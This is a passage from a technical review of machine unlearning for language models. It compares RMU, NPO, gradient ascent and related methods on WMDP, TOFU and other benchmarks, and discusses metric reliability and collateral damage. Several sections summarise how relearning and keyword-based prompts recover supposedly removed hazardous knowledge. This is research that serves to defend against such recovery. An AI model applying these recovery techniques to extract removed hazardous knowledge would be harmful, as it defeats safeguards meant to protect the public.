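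LUNAR and concept addition show that a representation-level method can avoid producing gibberish. Both keep the original activation as part of the target, so the later layers receive something closer to their usual input. However, a developer has to find a suitable direction first and check that the new behaviour does not spread to other requests.

### Are three layers enough?

RMU changes only the MLPs in three layers. Li and colleagues, who developed it, suggest that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it, and further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored performance. The post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* attributes much of the effect to "junk" in the activations, though some of the knowledge stayed inaccessible after the junk was removed.

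Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, argue that RMU's choice of layer has no theoretical basis and that one layer cannot cover all the places where the knowledge is vulnerable to recovery. To find the attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) that matter most for the forget set, their method, ALMPU, freezes the model, learns a scaling factor for each part of each head's output, and selects the heads with the largest factors. It then alternates RMU updates with small disturbances to those heads, to make the unlearning robust to changes in them. After further training on ten forget-set examples, biosecurity accuracy was 33% with ALMPU and 48% with RMU.

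Their results only partly support the objection. The most sensitive heads were concentrated in layers 5 to 9, so Li and colleagues' search had found a sensible place to apply RMU in Zephyr-7B even without a theory. Disturbing heads in all layers was slightly less effective than disturbing the selected ones, so the choice of heads seems to matter more than the number of layers. Adaptive RMU also weakens the objection about layer choice, because it works at most layers.

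Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, argue that hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap in a layer's activations, and that RMU's random target disturbs both indiscriminately. They propose a version that selects which features to disturb. The virology results fit this criticism, although using Wikitext as the retain set could also explain them.

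### Harmless questions that contain forget-set words

An ordinary question may happen to mention a word that is common in the forget set. Dang, Hoang and colleagues simulated this by taking MMLU questions and replacing one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. If anything, this should make most questions easier, because the replacement is obviously wrong. Unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B nevertheless did much worse:

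| Method | Accuracy lost, relative to the original model |
|---|---|
| RMU | 19.0% |
| Adaptive RMU | 30.2% |
| Random steering vector (adds noise to the original activation) | 20.8% |
| NPO, with two retain losses | 27.8% and 50.9% |
| SimNPO, with two retain losses | 44.4% and 47.9% |
| DPO with refusals, with two retain losses | 31.8% and 58.4% |

The problem therefore also affects preference-based methods, and on average affects them more. The main test used only this keyword, so the exact figures may differ for other words.

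Dang, Hoang and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears. RMU trains the model to produce a useless activation on forget-set text, which the model can easily recognize by its distinctive words. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, similarly found that RMU is highly sensitive to keywords, and that once the model detects a hazardous concept, it distorts the activations of all later tokens in the prompt. A single word in one answer option can therefore affect how the model processes everything after it. Wikitext does little to prevent this if it rarely contains these words.

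A longer target makes the problem worse. When Dang, Hoang and colleagues used RMU at layer 7, accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as they increased $c$. The same happened with $\beta$ in adaptive RMU. But larger values also help strengthen forgetting, so the researchers suggest choosing an earlier layer, where a shorter target is enough.

Their main remedy is *random noise augmentation*. During training, it adds a small random vector $\delta$ to the frozen model's activations on retain-set text, so the retain loss becomes

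$$\lVert h_\theta(t) - (h_{\text{orig}}(t) + \delta)\rVert_2^2$$

For preference-based methods, the retain loss trains the model to match the frozen model's output under the same noise. The noise is meant to make the model being trained less sensitive to small shifts in its activations, such as those caused by a stray word from the forget set.

The theory behind this is modest. Let $\eta$ be the variance of the disturbance from the forget-set word, $\nu$ the variance of the added noise, and $\rho$ the ratio between the sizes of the loss gradient with and without the word. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that the trained model resists the disturbance is approximately

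$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{\eta/\nu}}{1+\rho}\right)$$

With $\eta = \nu$ and $\rho = 1$, the probability is 0.35. More noise raises it, but never above one half, so the guarantee is weak. In practice, too much noise also lowered accuracy on the altered questions.

The experiments are more encouraging. Random noise augmentation recovered 82% of the lost accuracy for adaptive RMU and 83% for the random steering vector, with little change in WMDP or ordinary MMLU accuracy. It recovered only 34% for standard RMU, leaving the model about an eighth less accurate than the original on these questions. Recovery averaged 52% for preference-based methods.

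## How do the methods rank on standard benchmarks, and why do the rankings disagree?

Most results come from papers that introduce a method and rerun older ones for comparison, and each paper uses its own models, settings and measures. Comparisons that put many methods through the same tests also disagree, though they should be more reliable. Gradient difference (GradDiff) comes last of eight methods in one ranking and first in another, although both rankings are based on the same eight unlearned models.

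### The OpenUnlearning comparison

Both of those rankings come from Dorna and colleagues, who tested eight methods on TOFU with twenty authors to forget. They used a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters and allotted 27 tuning trials to each method, since tuning can improve even simple baselines considerably. They scored the results with ten metrics in three groups:

- *Forgetting* combines extraction strength, truth ratio, the probability of a paraphrased answer, and exact memorization (the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the correct tokens before them). Higher scores mean that less of the knowledge remains.
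- *Privacy* combines four attacks that try to detect whether a text was in the training data.
- *Utility* combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of the answers about forgotten authors, as rated by a gibberish detector. Both are relative to the original model.

The score for each group is a harmonic mean, and so is the overall score. The last two columns of the table show the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility alone and the arithmetic mean of all three group scores.

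| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Retain-only model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
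| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IDK fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

(UNDIAL trains the model towards its own earlier predictions after lowering the logit of each token to be forgotten.)

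SimNPO and RMU lead the overall ranking by a wide margin. NPO forgets more than either of them and preserves utility almost perfectly, but its low privacy score reduces its overall score to less than a third of theirs.

### Why forgetting too much lowers the privacy score

The retain-only model scores just 0.31 for forgetting because it can predict many tokens of an answer from the question and ordinary grammar. GradDiff's score of 0.97 means its model fails to predict even most of these tokens.

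This failure is easy to detect. Dorna and colleagues used TOFU's original procedure to generate comparable texts that were in no model's training data. An attack then compares how confidently the model predicts forget-set texts and these new ones. Its AUC is the probability that the model predicts a randomly chosen forget-set text more confidently than a randomly chosen new text. A model that has memorized the forget set gives an AUC near 1, and one trained on neither group should give about 0.5. As in MUSE, over-forgetting also reveals the forget set, because it pushes the AUC towards 0 and the attacker can simply reverse the guess.

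The privacy score measures how close a model's results are to the retain-only model's, so forgetting too little or too much lowers it. IDK fine-tuning forgets too little, while NPO, AltPO, DPO with refusals and GradDiff forget so much that all four score lower on privacy than the original model did before any unlearning.

How much privacy should count in the ranking depends on the purpose of unlearning. A person who has asked for erasure may not want anyone to know that their data was ever in the training set. The ranking without privacy has no penalty for over-forgetting, and six of the eight methods outscore the retain-only model they are supposed to imitate. Even so, it may seem more relevant for hazardous knowledge, where it hardly matters if an attacker works out that the model was once trained on virology papers.

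### How scoring and tuning affect the order

The harmonic mean heavily weights the lowest of the three scores. With an ordinary average, GradDiff would rise from last place to second, and RMU would fall from second to fourth. Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because a good method should do well on all three criteria. That is reasonable, but a privacy score of 0.06 then determines a method's rank almost regardless of its other scores.

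The rule for choosing which tuning trial to report also affects the ranking, though less obviously. Computing the privacy score requires a retain-only model, which a real developer would not have, so Dorna and colleagues picked each method's best trial by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. This favours over-forgetting. If one GradDiff trial had matched the retain-only model, with forgetting at 0.31 and utility at 0.99, its selection score would have been 0.47, and it would have lost to the trial with forgetting at 0.97, which scored 0.87. GradDiff then ranks lower because of the over-forgetting that the selection rule encouraged.

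SimNPO went through the same selection but still ended up close to the retain-only model. No SimNPO trial reached 0.5 on forgetting and 0.8 on utility, because such a trial would have had a selection score of 0.62 and replaced the one in the table. The loss may be the reason. At $\beta = 3.5$, the lower of the two values tried, and with no margin, the part of SimNPO's weight that depends on probability drops from 0.82 when a typical token has a probability of 0.9 to 0.16 when it has a probability of 0.5. SimNPO therefore nearly stops lowering the answer's probability while the answer is still fairly likely. This happened to leave it close to the right level of forgetting on TOFU, but other data or settings might give a different result.

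The trials also varied different settings for different methods. For NPO, Dorna and colleagues tried retain weights of 1, 2 and 5. For RMU, they varied the learning rate, the layer and the target length, but not the retain weight, which their loss formula omits. Li and colleagues had used retain weights between 350 and 1,600 for RMU, so a low weight may have contributed to RMU's utility score of 0.61.

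### A second comparison with the same software

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) used the OpenUnlearning software on a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. It reports TOFU's forget quality and model utility separately, without an overall score. It also reports PrivLeak, a privacy measure based on the same kind of attack. The best PrivLeak score is zero.

| Authors to forget | Measure | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
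|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Forget quality | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| 2 | Model utility | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| 2 | PrivLeak | 29.4 | 4.3 | −5.4 | −29.9 |
| 10 | Forget quality | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.988 | 0.466 |
| 10 | Model utility | 0.487 | 0.479 | 0.492 | 0.496 |
| 10 | PrivLeak | 11.8 | −8.1 | −12.4 | −10.4 |
| 20 | Forget quality | 0.942 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.581 |
| 20 | Model utility | 0.494 | 0.529 | 0.495 | 0.496 |
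| 20 | PrivLeak | 7.9 | −1.1 | −12.3 | 15.2 |

RMU's utility here is about the same as NPO's and SimNPO's, whereas Dorna and colleagues found a large drop. Its forget quality is the lowest of the four and varies most with the size of the forget set. When the forget set contains twenty authors, NPO's PrivLeak is closer to zero than RMU's, which reverses the order of their privacy scores in the OpenUnlearning comparison. In both studies, SimNPO comes closest to the retain-only model under these attacks.

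Much of the disagreement over RMU's utility may come from differing definitions of utility. Gupta and colleagues use TOFU's model utility, which covers only questions the model should still answer. Dorna and colleagues also include fluency on questions about the forgotten authors, which models trained with RMU often answer with nonsense. Even if RMU had preserved model utility perfectly, a fluency score of 0.44 would give the combined score of 0.61 that they report. Dorna and colleagues don't report the two parts separately, so their result is weak evidence that RMU damages other knowledge.

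RMU's lower forget quality is also less serious than it looks. Forget quality is a p-value, and all of RMU's values are far above the 0.05 needed to pass. Even if two sets of truth ratios came from the same distribution, the p-value would be below 0.5 about half the time. With two authors to forget, there are only 40 questions. NPO's 0.919 corresponds to a largest gap of 5/40 between the cumulative distributions, and RMU's 0.765 to a gap of 6/40. The difference between these gaps is equivalent to one question.

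The number of questions also affects comparisons between forget sets. A gap of 0.15 gives a p-value of about 0.77 with 40 questions, 0.02 with 200 and 0.0002 with 400, so a larger forget set requires a much closer match to reach the same p-value. The reported values imply that RMU's largest gap shrank from 0.15 to about 0.085 and then 0.055 as the forget set grew, even though its forget quality fell and then partly recovered. Forget quality is useful for detecting a failed method but is a poor way to rank several that pass.

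Gupta and colleagues show how much the choice of metric can matter. SPUL, which adds a learned prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, looks stable on its developers' accuracy measure, which stayed between 59% and 64% across all three forget-set sizes. But its forget quality fell from 0.266 with two authors to 0.001 with twenty. These results all come from ordinary questions. Adversarial prompts succeeded against the four weight-changing methods in 73% to 84% of cases on the smallest forget set.

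### Other models and other questions

The ranking can also change with the model, even when the measure stays the same. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning on facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. It defines "forget quality" as the percentage of the original model's accuracy that unlearning removes, unlike TOFU's forget quality, which is a p-value. The tests included both direct questions and questions that require a step of reasoning, such as finding the answer by elimination.

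| Model | Type of question | GA | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct | 72.0 | 71.9 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ruling out alternatives | 33.3 | 31.4 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Direct | 29.3 | 28.4 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Direct | 17.6 | 58.9 | 50.7 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU appeared barely to work when tested with direct questions, but well ahead of the other methods when tested with elimination questions. It preserved 99.2% of the model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, which is less impressive given how little the model forgot on direct questions. GA was level with NPO on two models and far behind it on the largest. GA keeps changing the model for as long as training lasts, so part of this variation may reflect how strongly each run changed it.

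### Testing the metrics themselves

Because the ranking depends so heavily on the metric, it matters which metrics measure knowledge reliably. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve metrics on models whose knowledge they had controlled. They trained 30 models on the facts about the twenty TOFU authors, presented as the original questions, as paraphrases or as biographies. Another 30 had never seen those facts, and some of these had trained on wrong answers or on biographies of celebrities, so that a metric could not separate the groups by format alone. A metric's *faithfulness* is how well it separates the two groups, again measured as an AUC.

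They also tested *robustness*, using about 400 unlearned models. They left out any that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that the metric in question did not count as unlearned. One test trained the models on the forget set again for a single pass and compared how quickly the metric rose with how quickly it rose in a retain-only model:

$$R = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\text{rise in the retain-only model}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model}}\right)$$

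If the unlearned model lacks the knowledge, the two models should learn it at about the same speed and $R$ should be close to 1. A low value means the metric had indicated forgetting in models that then relearned the facts unusually fast. The other test was quantization, storing each weight with only 4 bits. This adds no information, so a good metric should not rise afterwards.

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Relearning | Quantization |
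|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Attack based on loss | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Extraction strength ranked first among the twelve metrics. Truth ratio was the most faithful but did badly after relearning, and ROUGE scores overlapped considerably between models that had the knowledge and models that didn't. Three of the four attacks used for the privacy score took the last three places, mainly because quantization changed their results. This is a problem for the OpenUnlearning ranking, in which the methods differ most in their privacy scores. The twelve metrics did not include forget quality, although it is calculated from truth ratios.

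Wang, Han and colleagues reached the same conclusion about extraction strength in a different way. They compared five metrics before and after four kinds of attack, including relearning and attempts to read answers from the middle layers. An attack could change the scores, but they wanted the scores before and after to be linearly related, so that the models would keep the same ranking. Extraction strength met this standard best under relearning and when reading from the middle layers, the two attacks that disturbed the metrics most. They note that when a score changes after an attack, it is hard to tell whether the metric or the unlearning method is at fault, a problem that applies to both studies.

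For an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, extraction strength is

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens the model needs before it completes the rest exactly. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its score is 0.75, and if it needs 18, its score is 0.10. The metric is strict about wording. A model that knows the fact but prefers a different word near the end of the sentence will score close to zero.

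### Comparing forgetting at equal utility

A method that forgets more and damages more is neither better nor worse than one that does less of both, unless someone decides how much each is worth. Wang, Han and colleagues avoid this decision by first bringing all the methods to about the same utility and then comparing only how much they forget. They do this through the same weight averaging as in their GA results above:

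$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{orig}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the fully unlearned one. They look for the largest $\alpha$ that preserves 90% of the original extraction strength on other TOFU authors for Llama-2-7B, or 95% for Phi-1.5. Utility generally falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises, so they can find this value by repeatedly halving the range. If $\alpha = 0.5$ preserves enough, they try 0.75, and otherwise 0.25. This search needs no further training, whereas retuning each method until utility matched would take a lot of compute and be unpredictable.

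The table gives extraction strength on the forget set for Llama-2-7B after mixing, so lower is better.

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| GA with a KL retain loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| NPO with a KL retain loss | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| GA | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| IDK fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
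| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

On this model, GA with a retain loss did best at every forget-set size, although which retain loss worked better varied. NPO was close behind with ten authors and clearly weaker with two or twenty. With twenty authors, RMU and IDK fine-tuning forgot little once utility had been restored. They did better on some smaller forget sets. IDK fine-tuning was about level with NPO with two authors, and RMU was not far behind GradDiff with ten. The order was different on the smaller Phi-1.5, where NPO did best with two authors and plain GA did best with ten and twenty, though GA's success was mostly on exact wording.

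Without the mixing step, the scores can support very different conclusions. GA and RMU both had an extraction strength of practically zero on the forget set, which suggests perfect forgetting, but they also scored practically zero on everything else. NPO forgot less but preserved much more. In the ten-author run, the average weight on NPO's updates fell close to zero soon after the first pass, and its extraction strength hardly changed after that.

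Wang, Han and colleagues also found that ten authors were harder to forget than either two or twenty, so difficulty depends on which authors are in the forget set as well as how many.

Even when methods are matched on utility, their ranking depends on tuning. With ten authors, GradDiff's extraction strength was 0.34 at the recommended retain weight of $\lambda = 2$, 0.09 at $\lambda = 4$ and 0.45 at $\lambda = 10$, so it could have ranked first or behind RMU depending on the weight. NPO's extraction strength fell from 0.61 at $\lambda = 1$ to 0.11 at $\lambda = 20$. Results that use a low retain weight may therefore considerably understate NPO's performance, though the best weight will differ between retain losses and benchmarks.

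There is some reason to doubt the poor result for RMU. Wang, Han and colleagues' formula for it again has no weight on the retain loss, and their RMU model had lost all measurable knowledge of the other authors before mixing. They also show that mixing changes performance smoothly for GA, GradDiff, NPO and IDK fine-tuning, but not for RMU. Mixing a badly damaged model with the original may not match what a well-tuned RMU run would have achieved at the same utility.

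The matching was also only approximate. With twenty authors, extraction strength on the other authors ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across methods, when 90% of the original would have been about 0.74. Dorna and colleagues add that the procedure measures both forgetting and utility by extraction strength alone, so it cannot detect over-forgetting or garbled answers. Even so, comparing methods at equal utility is fairer than comparing overall scores, because it prevents a method from winning simply by damaging the model more. On that basis, the evidence that NPO forgets better than a carefully tuned GradDiff is weak.

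### Facts that follow from other facts

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, reached a similar result with real-world knowledge and a different way of matching utility. From a large database built partly from Wikipedia, they took 200 facts that Llama-3-8B had already learned and 200 that Qwen2.5-7B had. After each pass of unlearning, they checked what share of the model's answers about neighbouring facts had stayed the same. They used the last pass at which this share was above 80%, or the best available pass if none did.

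They tested whether someone could still infer a forgotten fact from related facts the model had kept. They asked the unlearned model about possible links between the people, places and organizations involved, with the options Yes, No and Unknown, and selected the links it affirmed with enough confidence. Another language model, o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how surely the target fact followed from those links. The unlearning score is the average proportion by which this rating fell after unlearning. On 50 test cases, o4-mini's ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students.

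For example, after unlearning, one model no longer assigned high confidence to the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and that company to Brookfield Place as its owner. The judge could infer the unlearned fact from these two links.

The table shows three of the settings in which all the methods listed kept more than 80% of neighbouring answers. The left number in each cell covers only the target fact, and the right number also includes what the judge could infer from related facts. NegGrad+ works much like GradDiff.

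| Model and training | GA | NPO | NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, added weights only (LoRA), facts as sentences | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0.18 → 0.01 | 0.15 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA, facts as questions | 0.15 → 0.10 | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.43 → 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights, facts as sentences | −0.02 → −0.09 | 0.14 → 0.06 | 0.70 → 0.53 |

When related facts are counted, each method ranks first in one of the three settings. Wei and colleagues conclude that, above the 80% threshold, GA, NPO, NegGrad+ and SCRUB (which uses the original model as a teacher for everything outside the forget set) are broadly comparable. All four generally did better than training on random labels. They did not test RMU. The format of the forget set often mattered more than the choice of method. NPO's score on Llama-3-8B rose from 0.18 to 0.69 when the facts appeared as questions instead of sentences, probably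 in part because the tests also used questions.

The 80% threshold sets a minimum for utility but does not make it equal across methods. In the Qwen setting, NegGrad+ forgot far more than GA but kept 85% of neighbouring answers, compared with 96% for GA. The study therefore cannot show which method better balances forgetting against utility, although its results make a fixed ranking look unlikely.

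Counting related facts lowered the unlearning score by at least 20% in most settings and by more than 30% in over half of them. The reduction tended to be largest when the model kept its neighbouring knowledge, because the facts from which it could infer the forgotten one tended to survive too. When Wei and colleagues enlarged the forget set until utility dropped sharply, the scores with and without related facts moved closer together, because the training had also destroyed many of the supporting facts.

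## Why does forgetting one fact damage others?

The loss of neighbouring facts that Wei and colleagues saw is an example of collateral damage, the loss of knowledge outside the forget set. Any of the three families of methods can cause it, because a language model doesn't store each fact in its own set of weights. The same weights help produce many answers, so changing them to suppress one answer also changes others.

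### How an update reaches other facts

Take a single weight matrix inside an MLP. For each token, an activation vector $a$ enters the matrix and an output vector leaves it. Let $g$ be the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to that output. One step of gradient ascent (GA) adds $\eta\, g\, a^\top$ to the matrix. If some other text sends the activation $a'$ into the same matrix, its output changes by

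$$\eta\,(a \cdot a')\,g$$

and the loss on its own answer, with gradient $g'$, rises by approximately

$$\eta\,(a \cdot a')\,(g \cdot g')$$

The update does not affect the other text if the two activations are at right angles. Otherwise it does, and the effect is harmful if the two gradients also point in similar directions. This is the G-effect of Wang, Zhou and colleagues for one matrix, with the sign reversed.

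The families differ in $g$ but not in $a$. NPO multiplies the GA update for each answer by a weight, which shrinks the update but keeps its direction. So for a single answer, NPO's update overlaps with other facts exactly as much as GA's. RMU replaces $g$ with a gradient that moves activations towards the random target, but the update still affects any text whose activations resemble those of the forget set.

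### France and Spain

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) measured this overlap in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. They computed the weight update that unlearns "The capital of France is Paris", penalizing only the answer, and measured its cosine similarity to the updates for other sentences. The similarity was 0.84 for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", so they describe the Spanish fact as being unlearned 84% as strongly as the French one.

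This number is a prediction from gradients, not a measured drop in the model's ability to name Madrid. It equals the relative rise in loss only for a very small step, and only if the two gradients have the same length. Other sentences overlapped with the French fact much less:

| Sentence | Overlap with the update for "The capital of France is Paris" |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
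| The French fact in German | 54% |
| The French fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The French fact in Russian | 16% |
| The French fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| Simple chemistry facts, such as what salt contains | 7–10% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

A different fact in the same English wording overlapped far more than the same fact in Portuguese, so the update seems to depend heavily on the form of the sentence. Form isn't the only factor, though, because false sentences with the same wording were hardly affected.

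The updates overlapped mainly because the activations were very similar across facts. The gradients were also similar, but less so. If one token dominates each update, the cosine between two updates is the cosine between their activations times the cosine between their gradients. Suppose the French fact has the activation $(4, 1, 0)$ and the Spanish one $(4, 0, 1)$, where the first number represents "a capital city comes next" and the others identify the country. The cosine between these activations is 0.94, so if the cosine between the gradients is 0.89, the updates overlap by 0.84. Without the shared first number, the activations would be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the overlap would be zero.

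Each entry of the update is one entry of $g$ times one entry of $a$, so a large shared activation affects a whole column of the matrix. Sondej and Yang observed the resulting stripes in the update. They used a third fact, "The capital of Italy is Rome", to find and remove the parts of the update likely to cause damage. They then compared the remaining damage to the Spanish fact with the effect on "France's capital is Paris", which the model should also forget. Removing whole rows and columns instead of individual weights cut the ratio of damage to wanted forgetting from 33% to 5%. Their unlearning method builds on this result.

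Sondej and Yang also ran gradient difference (GradDiff) and representation rerouting on Llama-3.1-8B. Neither lowered WMDP accuracy by more than one percentage point before the loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1%. This suggests both gradient-ascent and representation-level methods have trouble avoiding shared activations, although the test doesn't isolate that cause. Sondej and Yang didn't test a preference-based method.

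### Entities with no obvious connection

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, looked for damage between entities with less obvious connections than France and Spain, which are both countries. They expected to find it because of superposition. A list of 4,096 activations has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but a model stores information about far more people, places and things than that, so some of them must share directions.

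To measure the sharing, the researchers recorded a model's activations at each entity's name in several questions. They rescaled the activations to remove patterns common to all entities, and called two entities superposed if the cosine similarity between their rescaled activations reached 0.9 in at least one layer. They then used GA or NPO to unlearn entities that were superposed with a chosen target, but never the target itself. The unlearned entities came from a pool of 100,000 Wikidata entries, and the targets came from collections of general facts, biomedical terms and demographic groups. A larger model scored the answers to three questions about each entity as 0, 0.5 or 1.

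The average scores for Llama-3.1-8B before and after unlearning were:

| Targets and method | Entities to be forgotten | Superposed targets, never requested | Unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts, GA | 0.83 → 0.38 | 0.84 → 0.50 | 0.76 → 0.59 |
| General facts, NPO | 0.83 → 0.29 | 0.84 → 0.49 | 0.76 → 0.64 |
| Biomedical terms, GA | 0.81 → 0.52 | 0.83 → 0.51 | 0.74 → 0.67 |
| Biomedical terms, NPO | 0.81 → 0.46 | 0.83 → 0.44 | 0.74 → 0.70 |
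| Demographic groups, GA | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.85 → 0.28 | 0.74 → 0.65 |
| Demographic groups, NPO | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.85 → 0.31 | 0.74 → 0.66 |

For biomedical terms and demographic groups, the model lost more knowledge of the targets than of the entities it was supposed to forget. After one such run, a model repeated the word "known" when asked what Nintendo is. More often, the answers were fluent but described an unrelated film, game or piece of software.

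Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern with smaller losses. Averaged over both models, the targets' scores fell by 0.331 and those of unrelated entities by 0.082. When the researchers instead unlearned the same number of randomly chosen entities, the targets' scores fell by only 0.052. This is good evidence that overlap matters, but the comparison did not control for how thoroughly the models forgot each set of entities.

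It is less clear how unconnected these entities were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text overlap between their names averaged only 0.07, but their similarity in meaning, as measured by a separate language model, averaged 0.66. Li, Zhu and colleagues call this similarity moderate, but they give no figure for random pairs, so some of the damage may reflect ordinary relatedness between the entities.

Training for less time reduced the damage, but it also reduced the forgetting. On demographic groups, one pass of GA lowered scores by 0.07 for the targets and 0.03 for the entities to be forgotten. After eight passes, the drops were 0.86 and 0.80. With NPO, the final drops were 0.78 and 0.72.

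GA and NPO did about equal harm overall, with average drops of 0.32 and 0.34 for the targets. The formula above predicts this, since NPO's weighting doesn't change the direction of each answer's update. However, the retain entities seem to have been used in training only in a later repair step, so the results don't show how either method would behave with a retain loss. Li, Zhu and colleagues did not test a representation-level method.

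### Penalizing common words

Most words in a forget-set passage are ordinary, but the forget loss usually covers all of them. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* that this is why models collapse. In their example, "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", only the name and "killed" identify the fact. If training also penalizes words like "when", "did" and "get", the model loses abilities it needs for almost every other task.

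The evidence comes from deleting one token of a question at a time and measuring how much the average log-probability of the answer's tokens changes. A large fall means the model relied on the deleted token. In the collapsed model, no part of the question about Paty influenced the answer, which was nonsense.

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. A model that outputs nonsense for every prompt will ignore all the words in a question, whatever caused the collapse. The explanation could be tested directly by leaving common words out of the forget loss and checking whether the model still collapses, but the paper reports no such experiment.

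Evidence from other work is mixed. Sondej and Yang wrote short forget-set sentences containing little besides the hazardous fact, and say this greatly reduced the damage, though they give no figures. But weighted gradient ascent prevents collapse by letting the penalty on each token fade, without exempting common words. How long the penalty lasts may therefore matter more than which words it covers.

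Gradient ascent (GA) only weakly lowers the probability of tokens that are already likely, so damage to common words should also appear late in unlearning. For example, GA starts to strongly lower the probability of "of" after "in the genre" only once other updates have made "of" less likely.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested GA and NPO, each with two retain losses, as well as RMU and task vectors. The task-vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. The researchers did not measure the penalty on common words separately for each method, but they found RMU less prone to collapse, even though its forget loss also covers every token. This is probably because RMU's loss has a minimum.

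### Are methods either reversible or destructive?

The same paper concludes that current methods face a dilemma. Either the forgotten knowledge is easy to recover, or the model's general abilities collapse.

To test recovery, the researchers identified the words in each question that had most influenced the original model's output. They then added an instruction such as "Your answer should focus on" followed by different combinations of those words. The table shows the percentage of apparently forgotten answers that this recovered.

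| Forget set | GA, cross-entropy retain loss | GA, KL retain loss | NPO, cross-entropy retain loss | NPO, KL retain loss | Task vectors | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 27.7 | 38.7 | 73.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 9.5 |
| Harry Potter | 42.9 | 22.5 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 14.3 |
| WMDP biosecurity | 60.3 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 39.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 |

The averages for the three forget sets range from about 31% to 54%, which supports the first half of the dilemma for most methods. RMU is an exception on news and Harry Potter, where more than 85% of the forgotten answers stayed forgotten under this mild attack. These results may come from few questions, since 2 out of 21 would give 9.5%.

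The WMDP row is weak evidence of recovery because the procedure tries several prompts for each four-option question. If one correct answer counts as a recovery, a model guessing randomly and independently on three prompts would succeed 58% of the time. The paper does not report how often the procedure would seem to recover facts from a model that never knew them.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues trained slightly longer than recommended and tested five checkpoints per method, recording recoveries and irrelevant or nonsensical answers. NPO with a KL retain loss moved from easy recovery towards nonsense, with a partial compromise in between. RMU stayed fairly coherent, but its recovery rate was hard to reduce further. These runs show a trade-off, but they do not show that every method must end up at one extreme or the other.

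### Forget sets that contain things the model never knew

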